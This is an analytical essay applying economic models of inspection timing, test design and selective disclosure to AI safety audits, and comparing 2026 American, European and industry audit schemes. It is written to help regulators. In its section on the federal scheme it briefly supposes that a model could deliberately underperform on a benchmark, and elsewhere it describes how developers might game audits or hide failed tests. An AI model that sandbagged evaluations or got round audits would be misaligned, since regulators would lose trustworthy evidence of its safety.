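In the two-phase example, the regulator doesn't have to hold the interim audit every time. If the developer can't tell during the first phase whether an audit is coming, a 74% chance of one is enough to deter it from skipping that phase. A developer that skips the first phase loses 2 on average when the audit takes place and gains 5.6 when it doesn't, because without the audit it skips the second phase too. If the developer learns at the start that there will be no interim audit, it skips both phases.

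Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator that commits at the start to a policy for inspecting a firm over a long period. The firm's quality rises and falls at random, but more effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection makes the current quality public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. Reputation, rather than fines, gives the firm its reason to make an effort, so the model suits a regulator with weak legal penalties.

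If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. Suppose the effect of today's effort on quality fades at a rate of 10% a month, and the firm makes the effort only if it expects at least half the effect to remain at the next inspection. With announced dates, motivation is weakest just after an inspection, so inspections must be no more than 6.9 months apart. With random inspections, an average gap of 10 months is enough, because the chance of an inspection the next day is the same even just after one has taken place.

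Random inspection dates are worse than fixed ones for gathering information. If random inspections are 10 months apart on average, about a tenth come within a month of the last one, when little has changed, and about one in seven come after more than 20 months. Varas and colleagues therefore find that periodic reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants to learn and the firm needs little extra motivation. They give aircraft checks as an example, and say surprise visits work better for restaurant hygiene.

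If both purposes matter, the regulator should not inspect a firm again for a fixed period after each inspection. When that period ends, it should inspect some firms at once and put the rest on a list for random inspection. The pause avoids inspections that would reveal little, and the random list keeps firms from relaxing after the pause ends.

American nursing homes provide evidence that predictable inspections affect behaviour. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* reports that homes make less effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and more as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern, so the extra effort benefits patients. According to a model based on these estimates, making inspections unpredictable would increase effort as much as holding 10% more of them. This gain is useful but modest, and AI developers may respond differently.

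The best timing also depends on whether effort mainly brings breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns, according to research that Cetemen and colleagues mention. Suppose carelessness gives a project a 20% chance each month of an accident that ends it. A careless developer then has only a 26% chance of reaching an audit in the sixth month, so the threat of that audit does little to deter it. The regulator needs the developer to fear an audit soon, and with random timing, one could come in any month.

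If good work instead leads to a breakthrough that finishes the project, a developer that shirks is less likely to finish before the audit and so more likely to face it. The regulator can then audit on a fixed date and avoid paying to audit projects that have already succeeded. Keeping a model secure is more like preventing breakdowns, and developing a new safeguard is more like seeking a breakthrough. A regulator might therefore check security at random times and review progress on safeguards at fixed dates.

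Random timing can help even with a single review. In another of Cetemen and colleagues' examples, also with a project of length 1.5, the best fixed date gives the employer a payoff of 0.0785. The employer can raise this to 0.0828 by holding the review at time 0.095 with probability 72% and at time 0.817 otherwise, without telling the employee which. The late review provides more motivation than the first phase needs, which makes up for the weak evidence in the early review. The early review leaves more work to use as a reward. The gain is only about 5%, and the employer must again commit to the plan.

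A regulator can change both the tests and their dates over time. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the principal chooses how to monitor the agent. To sustain effort indefinitely, it looks for bad news that ends the relationship at once, and this news becomes rarer but more precise over time. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021), the principal also wants the agent to report its own lapses. In the principal's best equilibria, inspections happen at regular intervals, and the principal suspends them while the agent admits it isn't complying. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer that reports a problem fix it before the next audit, but it would have to make sure the developer couldn't release the model in the meantime.

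### Separate tests or one joint test

A regulator that wants a model to meet several standards can test for all of them at once or one at a time. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) shows that the better choice depends on whether the agent being tested really improves or only pretends to. In the paper, a principal tests an agent on two criteria. The principal must never accept an unqualified agent and, subject to that, wants to accept as many qualified agents as possible. It commits to accepting anyone who passes both tests.

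In bank regulation, for example, a firm can get round separate tests. A bank has to meet one standard for liquid assets and another for leverage. If the regulator checks liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets, pass, and then sell them to improve its leverage ratio for the second test. It passes both tests without meeting both standards at the same time. A joint test, which checks both at once, prevents this. If banks can pass only by really improving, every bank that passes the joint test meets both standards. The regulator can then set the tests at exactly the standards it wants met and get the best possible result.

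An AI developer could copy the bank by adjusting its model between audits. It might train the model to refuse more requests before an audit of dangerous uses, then undo some of that training before an audit of whether the model still helps security researchers. If an interim audit covers one standard and the final audit the other, the developer can pass both even though no version of the model meets both standards. The final audit should therefore test one version against every standard, even if earlier audits covered some of them.

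If the agent only fakes its qualifications, separate tests in a fixed order are better. The principal has to set both tests above its true standards, because otherwise an unqualified agent could pass by faking. But with the higher bars, some qualified agents would also fail unless they exaggerate, and separate tests make it easier for them to do so.

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort and the two criteria partly conflict, so that looking better on one makes it harder to look good on the other. In Qiu and Shan's geometric model, when the criteria's boundaries meet at 45 degrees, one qualified agent would need 1.15 units of effort to pass both raised tests at once. That is more than acceptance is worth, so the agent would give up. With separate tests, it could pass the first with 0.21 units and the second with 0.70, for a total of 0.91. Separate tests also take less effort for unqualified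 agents, but Qiu and Shan prove that suitably strict tests still keep all of them out.

Sometimes the regulator can't run both tests at once, perhaps because different agencies are responsible for them. If the agent really improves, the regulator can choose the order at random and not reveal which test came first. The agent then can't safely prepare for one test at a time, so it prepares for both. In Qiu and Shan's main model, this works as well as a joint test unless the two criteria conflict so strongly that their boundaries meet at an angle of less than 30 degrees.

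These results require only enough time between tests for the developer to change something, so a regulator that suspects faking could run separate tests in the last weeks before release. It would need to know whether the developer is faking or really changing its model, because separate tests work against faking but let a developer that really changes its model pass without meeting both standards.

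## When the developer can test in private and choose what to show

Even if a developer can't fake results, it may be able to run an evaluation several times inside the company, or hire several outside testers under confidentiality agreements, and give the regulator only the results it likes. The replacement theorem assumes that everyone sees every result. Without that assumption, how much the regulator can learn from a pass depends on how many failures the developer could have hidden.

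### One pass out of five attempts

Suppose all safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass a test. As before, the regulator starts with a 0.6 probability that the model is safe. One public pass raises this to 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, well above the 0.8 needed for release.

Now suppose the developer can run the test five times in secret and show one pass. A safe model always has a pass to show. If the runs err independently, a dangerous model has one with probability $1-0.9^5$, or 0.41. The regulator's probability of safety after seeing a pass is then

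$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times 0.41}\approx 0.786.$$

A regulator who knows about the five attempts therefore refuses release. With four attempts, the figure would have been 0.81 and the regulator would have allowed release.

Secret testing leaves both the developer and the regulator worse off. With a single public run, the developer has a 64% chance of release and the regulator has an expected payoff of 0.44. With five secret attempts, the chance of release and the regulator's payoff both fall to zero. If the regulator treated a reported pass as if it came from a single public run, its expected payoff would be −0.06.

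The developer of a safe model has a way out, which is to show all five passes. A dangerous model would produce five in a row only once in 100,000 times. The regulator can also ask for more than one pass, but how much this helps depends on how many attempts the developer had:

| Secret attempts | Dangerous models with at least one pass | Probability of safety if the developer must show one | Dangerous models with at least two passes | Probability of safety if the developer must show two |
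|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.94 | – | – |
| 5 | 41% | 0.79 | 8% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.70 | 26% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.63 | 61% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.60 | 97% | 0.61 |

Two passes out of five secret attempts are slightly better evidence than one public pass. Two passes out of fifty are almost worthless.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this problem. A sender saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show a receiver at most one or three of them. Receivers knew how many pieces existed and became more sceptical as the number rose, but they were still too optimistic in every version of the experiment. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to show a fixed number of results does little when many more exist, because senders already show as many as they are allowed and pick the best ones. A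 minority of senders held back favourable evidence that would have misled the receiver, but it would be unwise to base a rule for AI companies on that restraint.

The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent across attempts. If a dangerous model that fails the test once will fail it every time, four more attempts don't help the developer, and the probability that a model is safe given a pass is still 0.94. Secretly repeating the same test is then harmless for the same reason that a second public audit added no information in an earlier section, which is that the errors repeat. To benefit from private testing, the developer would have to try different tests or different versions of the model.

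### Making the test harder to compensate

Arieli and Stewart ask how well a developer can do when all its testing is private. In their model, the receiver doesn't see how many tests the developer ran or any result it withholds. The developer can't forge a result, and when it shows one, the receiver learns how that test was designed.

Their answer, for a sender that always wants the same decision, is surprisingly simple. The sender repeats one test as often as it can, shows its best result, and makes the test hard enough to offset the extra attempts. In the running example, the developer's ideal is for 37.5% of dangerous models to end up with a pass. With five attempts, the pass rate $f$ on each attempt must satisfy

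$$1-(1-f)^5=0.375,$$

which gives $f=0.09$. A pass would mean 0.94 at face value, but the regulator discounts it to exactly 0.8 and releases the model. The chance of release is 0.75, as high as if the developer had committed to publishing everything. The regulator's payoff is zero, also as before.

The regulator needs to know how likely each number of attempts is, but not the exact number. Suppose every attempt has a 20% chance of being the last one possible, so the average is again five. The original test, which 10% of dangerous models pass, is then strict enough, and one pass gives 0.81. This is because the many developers with only one or two attempts affect the result more than the few with a dozen.

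Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can reach its full-commitment payoff under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response to unexpected disclosures, one that the sender never prefers to the decisions it is aiming for. Refusing release is such a response for a developer that always wants release. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that a developer and a regulator would find it.

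The condition that the developer runs at least one test matters even if it rarely fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer couldn't test, perhaps because no qualified auditor was free. It then has nothing to show, and the regulator can't tell it apart from a developer hiding failures. The regulator refuses both, including some safe models, and the best chance of release falls from 0.75 to 0.675. Arieli and Stewart show that a small chance of this kind does no harm to the sender only when the sender's ideal plan already leads to its least favourite decision some of the time in every state. Here that decision is refusal, and the ideal plan releases every safe model, so any chance of being unable to test lowers the best chance of release.

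### A public test followed by secret ones

It may be more realistic to assume that the developer holds one public audit and then keeps testing in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei study this case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, where the receiver doesn't know how many further tests the sender can run.

If the regulator can only release or refuse the model, secret tests need not hurt the developer, because it has no reason to test again after its best public test. That test leads to a belief of either 0 or 0.8. Dai and colleagues call these beliefs credible because the developer can't gain by revealing more.

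A third option changes this. Suppose the regulator allows release to a small group of vetted customers at 0.8 and general release at 0.95. Limited release is worth 1 to the developer and general release is worth 1.1. With commitment, the developer would still choose the test that leads to 0 or 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.75. Without commitment, it would be tempted to run a perfect test in secret after a public pass. If the model proved safe, it would show the result and get general release. If not, it would hide the result and hope for limited release.

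The regulator anticipates this, so when no further result appears after a public pass, it suspects that the developer found something bad. Its estimate of the probability that the model is safe drops below 0.8, and the developer loses limited release as well. If the regulator thinks the developer is equally likely to have one secret test or none, the developer's best possible payoff is 0.72 under the paper's formula, compared with 0.66 from a public test that revealed everything. The loss from secret testing is small here, but Dai and colleagues construct cases where it is nearly as large as the gap between full commitment and full disclosure.

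The loss depends on the regulator being unsure how many more tests the developer can run, which is the most useful part of the result for regulators. If everyone knows that the developer can run exactly three more tests, it can prove that it has hidden nothing by running three empty ones and showing all the results. If the regulator is nearly certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the developer gets nearly its full payoff.

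Arieli and Stewart's more optimistic conclusion comes partly from the beliefs they allow the regulator to hold. In their main theorem, the regulator may refuse a model even after unexpected proof that it is safe, and this threat keeps the developer to the plan. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept proof. Arieli and Stewart show that if they add a similar requirement, their condition for a developer that always wants the same decision becomes the condition about credible beliefs. The two papers agree when the only choice is between release and refusal.

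Suspicion can also help the regulator. When the receiver can't rule out any number of secret tests, Dai and colleagues find another equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything in its first public test, because the receiver would assume the worst if it revealed less. In the running example, the regulator would get 0.60 instead of zero. The theory gives no basis for predicting which equilibrium will occur.

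### Having to show the earlier results too

In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) studies a rule that requires less than full disclosure. The sender may test in private for as long as it likes, but to show any result it must show all the earlier ones. Lou compares this to a professor who cannot report that a journal accepted a paper without also reporting that a better journal rejected it first.

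This rule solves the problem of the five attempts. If a dangerous model fails and then passes, the developer can't show the pass without also showing the failure, which proves that the model is dangerous. The developer has a useful result to show for only the 10% of dangerous models that pass on the first attempt, so the probability that a model that passes is safe is 0.94 again.

The developer can still hide any results that come after the last one it shows. If both limited and general release are possible, it would again be tempted to run a secret test after reaching 0.8 and report the result only if it was good. Lou shows that the sender should then choose only tests that leave it with no reason to test further in secret. The developer would have to aim for 0.95, and its expected payoff would be 0.69. The regulator may well like this outcome because it pushes the developer towards stronger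 evidence.

To enforce such a rule, someone has to number the tests. An auditor could number its own tests, but a developer could hire another auditor and start again at number one.

### What a missing result means

In all these models, the regulator has to draw conclusions about results it doesn't see. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes the economist Paul Milgrom's classic argument about silence. The firm with the most favorable information discloses it. The audience then knows that a silent firm doesn't have it, so the firm with the next most favorable information discloses too. This continues until the audience assumes that any silent firm has the least favorable information.

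This argument requires the audience to know that the firm has information. If everyone knows that the developer in the example ran the test and published nothing, they can infer that the model failed. If the audit may never have happened, the developer may be silent because it has no result to publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with bad enough news then stay quiet and look the same as sellers with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds that managers in this situation disclose only part of what they know.

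How far a developer can exploit this depends on where the regulator starts. At 0.6 it refuses an untested model anyway, so silence gains the developer nothing. Suppose instead that a company has a good record and the regulator starts at 0.85, enough for release without an audit. Let $a$ be the chance that the developer took the test in private. After silence, the probability of safety is

$$\frac{0.85(1-a)}{0.85(1-a)+0.15(1-a)+0.15\times 0.9\,a}.$$

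This probability stays above 0.8 as long as $a$ is below about 0.32. If the regulator thinks that three in ten developers have such a test, it releases the silent developers' models, including those that failed. If it thinks half of them do, the probability falls to 0.75 and it refuses all of these models, including those from developers that never had a test.

People seem not to be sceptical enough when a sender reveals nothing. Farina and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which receivers made this mistake and senders took advantage of it by hiding bad results. Studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found more concealment than the theory predicts.

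### What a public register would change

A register lists each audit before it takes place, with the auditor, the version of the model, the test and the date. In the last example, it mainly helps by showing the regulator whether a developer held a test, so the regulator no longer has to rely on a guess about $a$. If the register lists an audit and no result appears, the model failed. If it lists no audit, the regulator's probability stays at 0.85. When three developers in ten hold a test, the regulator can now refuse the models that failed, which raises its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.41.

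In the example of the five attempts, the regulator can see from the register which row of the table applies. The register also removes the uncertainty that Dai and colleagues' negative result depends on, but only if the register is complete. A regulator can't easily find out about every test inside a company, but it can announce that only results from audits registered in advance will count towards release.

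A developer could still rehearse in private before it registers an audit. If errors are independent from run to run, rehearsing doesn't matter, because a dangerous model still has only a 10% chance of passing the registered run. Rehearsing does matter if a test always makes the same errors on the same models. Suppose there are five tests, and each always passes its own tenth of dangerous models, independently of the others. The developer can try all five in private and register one that its model passes. A registered pass would then be worth 0.786, the same as without a register. The auditor or regulator should therefore choose the test, preferably after the developer has registered. To keep the developer from training on the questions, the auditor could publish only a digital fingerprint of them in advance and reveal the questions later.

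Registers in other fields show that a register's usefulness depends heavily on enforcement. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, examined the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials and found that more than 90% of such trials in economics were never registered. Only half of the registered trials were registered before they began, and researchers later added results for only about a third. Most entries were too vague to commit researchers to one analysis. Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee compliance. Dai and colleagues cite a study of American drug trials that were legally required to report results in 2018 and 2019, which found that only about 41% did so within the one-year limit.

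Abrams and colleagues argue that banning late registration can increase the total number of registrations, because researchers who are allowed to register late prefer to wait and see whether the result is worth registering. When they fitted their model to the register's data, a ban had this effect under several sets of assumptions. AI audits have a stronger reason for a ban, since a developer who can register an audit after seeing the result can leave the failures unregistered.

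### When openness discourages testing

A register can also lead a company to test less. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares public and hidden testing of a product that the regulator would otherwise leave on the market. In the model, the company dislikes selling an unsafe product, but less than the regulator does.

A simplified version shows the effect. The regulator starts at 0.85, and the developer can run a free test with three possible results. Safe models get an all-clear 80% of the time and a mild warning 20% of the time. Dangerous models get a mild warning 40% of the time, and otherwise the test proves them dangerous. A mild warning lowers the probability of safety to 0.74, so a regulator who sees one refuses release. The developer gains 1 from releasing a safe model, and the table shows two possible losses from releasing a dangerous one:

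| Developer's loss from a dangerous release | Testing | Does the developer test? | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | No | 0.25 |
| 1 | Hidden | Yes | 0.61 |
| 2 | Public | Yes | 0.68 |
| 2 | Hidden | Yes | 0.61 |

With the smaller loss, the developer avoids a public test because a mild warning would prevent a release it still wants. When it can test in private, it does. It then withdraws the model if the test proves the model dangerous, and otherwise says nothing. The regulator gains from those withdrawals. With the larger loss, the developer tests whether or not it can do so in private, and private testing only lets it hide mild warnings.

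Herresthal proves a general version of this result. If the regulator is sufficiently inclined to keep the product, hidden testing is better for both sides when their interests differ a lot, and worse for the regulator when they differ little. In AI the interests may differ a lot, so hidden testing may be better even for the regulator. But the result applies only if the developer can choose not to test. If the law requires the audit, the developer can't avoid bad news by staying ignorant, and the regulator gets 0.68 whether testing is hidden or public. A register therefore works best alongside mandatory audits. For tests beyond those, a duty to publish every result could lead developers to look less for problems.

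Restricting retests may also make faking more attractive. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) models a researcher who can run repeated experiments in private or pay to fake a positive one. Preregistration allows only one experiment. In a numerical example, the researcher would run up to four experiments without preregistration and then give up. With preregistration, a researcher who fails once fakes the result, because they can't make another honest attempt. The quality of published work, measured as true claims minus false ones, falls from 0.204 to zero. If faking were impossible, preregistration would raise it to 0.30.

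Felgenhauer finds that preregistration improves quality if researchers care enough about whether their claims are true. For AI audits, the risk from private testing is smaller if an outside auditor tests a version of the model that the developer can no longer change.

### Whether reputation can replace commitment

A developer that releases many models has a further reason to be honest, since the regulator may stop trusting it after a lie. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) examines how far this concern for future trust can replace commitment. In the model, a long-lived sender learns the truth in each period and makes an unverified claim about it to a new receiver, who sees a record of past claims and outcomes.

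Suppose a developer knows whether each of its models is safe, and the regulator can rely only on what the developer reports. If the regulator would never believe the developer again after one false claim, a developer that lies gains 1 now and loses an average of 0.6 on every later release. Honesty is the better choice if the developer values each release at least 62.5% as much as the one before. If the current model is worth ten times as much as any later one, that minimum rises to about 94%. Reputation therefore does least to keep a developer honest when the developer believes that one model will decide its future.

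The developer would ideally call 37.5% of its dangerous models safe, giving it a 75% chance of release, but it can't achieve this through reputation. To remain believable while sometimes lying, it must lose as much from each exposed lie as it gained, usually because the regulator ignores it for a period. Its average payoff falls to 0.6, the same as if it always told the truth. Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match its commitment payoff only if receivers learn the truth without error and the sender's ideal plan never involves choosing at random between two claims about the same state.

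Honesty is worth 0.6 to the regulator, while the developer's ideal rate of lying is worth nothing to it. In *Honestly Dishonest* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, Best and Quigley warn that the sender, here the developer, often has little incentive to move to the honest equilibrium because it earns the same in both.

Errors in the record make honesty less profitable. If the record correctly shows with probability $p$ whether a released model was safe, the regulator will sometimes punish an honest developer, and the developer's average payoff is at most $0.6(2-1/p)$. This limit is 0.53 if the record is right 90% of the time and 0.40 if it is right 75% of the time. For AI, the record could be quite inaccurate, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years, and harm from a safe one may look like the developer's fault.

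Best and Quigley's remedy is to show receivers less. An intermediary watches the full record and publishes only a rating, good or bad. It checks the sender's claims over long periods, and receivers don't know when the next check will come. This brings the sender close to its commitment payoff. Best and Quigley compare the rating scheme to a 2002 rule that made American brokers publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices reacted more strongly to them. A regulator should be careful about copying the rating scheme, because in the running example the developer's commitment payoff leaves the regulator with nothing.

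Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, finds that the receiver (here, the regulator) may not need to learn the truth, because it can count the messages of the sender (the developer) instead. If a developer calls more than 75% of its models safe over a long period, the regulator starts ignoring its reports. Within this quota, a developer that gains equally from every release has no reason to favour dangerous models over safe ones, so it may as well include all the safe ones.

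The quota's effectiveness is fragile because it depends on that indifference. If dangerous models were even slightly more profitable, perhaps because they were more capable, the developer would fill its quota with them first. Only 47% of the models it called safe would then be safe, though the number it called safe would not change. If liability made dangerous models slightly less profitable, the quota would work better, because the developer would strictly prefer to include the safe ones.

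| Basis for trusting the developer | What the regulator must observe | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, always correct | Every past claim and whether each released model was safe | 0.60 |
| Full record, correct 90% of the time | The same, with errors | 0.53 |
| Summary rating | A rating from an intermediary that sees claims and outcomes | Close to 0.75 |
| Quota on claims | Only the developer's past claims | 0.75 |

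The last figure also requires the parties to be extremely patient and allows their choices to be slightly worse than their best ones. Jain notes that earlier work with a fixed degree of patience found instead that repetition didn't help the same kind of sender at all. The count under a quota is also informative only after many releases, and a company that releases four major models a year would take five years to reach twenty.

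## How current AI audits compare with these conditions

A reputation for honesty takes years to build, so governments mostly rely on laws and agreements to get developers to test their models and report the results. In the running example, the regulator can refuse to release a model. The American and European rules of late 2026, however, mostly ask developers to assess their own models and report on them, and usually leave the release decision to the developer.

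### Federal testing before release

The main federal scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

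The scheme therefore allows an interim audit and a later one, and the result of the first determines whether the second takes place. Su and colleagues' trials showed that exempting models from a final audit is dangerous when the developer designs the interim one. The government designs it here, so the danger is smaller, unless a model or its developer can deliberately underperform on the benchmark.

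Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

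Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system, and the government has some leverage outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that expects this kind of intervention may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

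Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, though the government would still make the final decision.

### What the states require

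California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

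When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

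The developer must follow its own published framework, and the penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million. If it commits in the framework to testing every three months, that commitment is legally binding. The law therefore gives the developer some of the power to commit that the baseline assumes it lacks. But the developer can withdraw the commitment by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

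The duty to publish results covers assessments made under the framework. A developer that runs another test outside it may be able to withhold the result, although it is prohibited from making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This resembles the selective disclosure models in the last section, in which the developer can hide a result but can't forge one.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires an annual audit. When the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the governor's office listed maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties can't sue under the act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

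Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Wilson Sonsini says the requirement starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so no developer has to undergo such an audit yet.

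Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit mainly examines the developer's conduct, so a good result gives only indirect evidence that a particular model is safe.

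The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But the audit provisions don't prohibit the developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, so auditors may still have a reason to be lenient.

The fixed schedule solves one problem from the theory, which is that a regulator expecting a clean result has little reason to pay for an audit. In Illinois, the statute sets the interval and the developer pays.

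The bill sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If an audit catches skipped work with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine deters a company only from skipping work that costs less than $800,000. That fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must have the audit, and these companies may worry more about bad publicity.

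California enacted two laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the country's first standards for independent AI audits. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* notes that the registry need not be fully working until January 2029. The registry also lists auditors rather than audits, so it wouldn't reveal a failed test that a developer had kept quiet.

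In December, California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would go much further. It would place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). It would let state officials halt training in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California Bill Would Place Third-Party Safety Auditors In Major AI Companies*, 2026).

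Auditors who work inside a company could inspect at any time, so the developer couldn't relax after a visit as it can with annual audits. The power to halt training matters at least as much as the auditors' presence, because an interim audit is worthless if nobody acts on an alarm, as the earlier example of internal use showed. But the state could stop training only in an emergency, and a slow accumulation of worrying results might not count as one.

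### Europe's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market and reports to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

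The code also requires lighter evaluations during development. The company chooses what triggers them, such as elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. It normally brings in independent evaluators for the full assessment, with exceptions such as when it can't find qualified ones. It also has to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

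The developer therefore decides when interim evaluations happen and largely what they measure. In the replacement model, tests that a developer designs for itself can leave the regulator no better off, however many there are. Unlike the regulator in that model, the AI Office can ask for more information and carry out its own evaluations.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows much larger fines than the American laws do, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

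### What the companies have promised

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord includes independent audits and internal controls but is a form of self-regulation.

The companies added dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes the standards it is supposed to meet, and an auditor could start a month before those standards are settled.

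Companies' own safety frameworks were more specific about intervals, at least in their early versions. They defined intervals partly in effective compute, the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

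These rules lead to different numbers of audits. If a new model has 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the doubling rule produces about six evaluations, the fourfold rule three and the sixfold rule two. All three have the advantage of timing audits by how much a model has changed rather than by the calendar.

Later versions moved away from compute. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tied full assessments mainly to planned deployments. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions called for regular evaluations without giving a number. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 introduced public risk reports every three to six months. Reports at fixed intervals are easier for outsiders to check than a compute threshold, because they can see whether each report has appeared, but they are less suited to catching a sudden change during a training run.

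The table compares the public schemes:

| Scheme | When tests or audits happen | Who sees the results | Must the developer disclose later results? | Decision that follows | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | During development, then up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Federal agencies, and others as they see fit | No | Whether the model is "covered"; no formal power to block release | None in the order |
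| California SB 53 | Company's own assessments, with summaries at release and every three months for internal use | Public sees release summaries; only the state sees internal-use summaries | Yes, if made under its framework | No approval step | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No annual outside audit | Public and state, depending on the report | Yes, for required reports | No approval step | $1 million, then $3 million |
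| Illinois act | Outside audit every year from 2028, plus reports like California's | Public sees a redacted audit; only the state sees internal-use summaries | Yes | No approval step | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Light tests during development, full assessment before release, then updates | AI Office sees the report; the public sees at most a summary | Yes, for signatories | Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
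| White House accord | Auditor hired by the end of 2026; no date for finishing audits | Not part of the December deadlines | No | None | None |
| Assure Act (a bill) | Auditors permanently inside companies | – | – | State could halt training in an emergency | Not yet law |

### What regulators see that the public doesn't

The baseline assumes that the regulator sees only what is public, which is clearly wrong for several of these schemes. The NSA's benchmark results are classified, California exempts internal-use summaries from its public records law, and the EU's AI Office receives more than companies publish. Even before these schemes, the Congressional Research Service notes, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, with no provision for public transparency about the tests.

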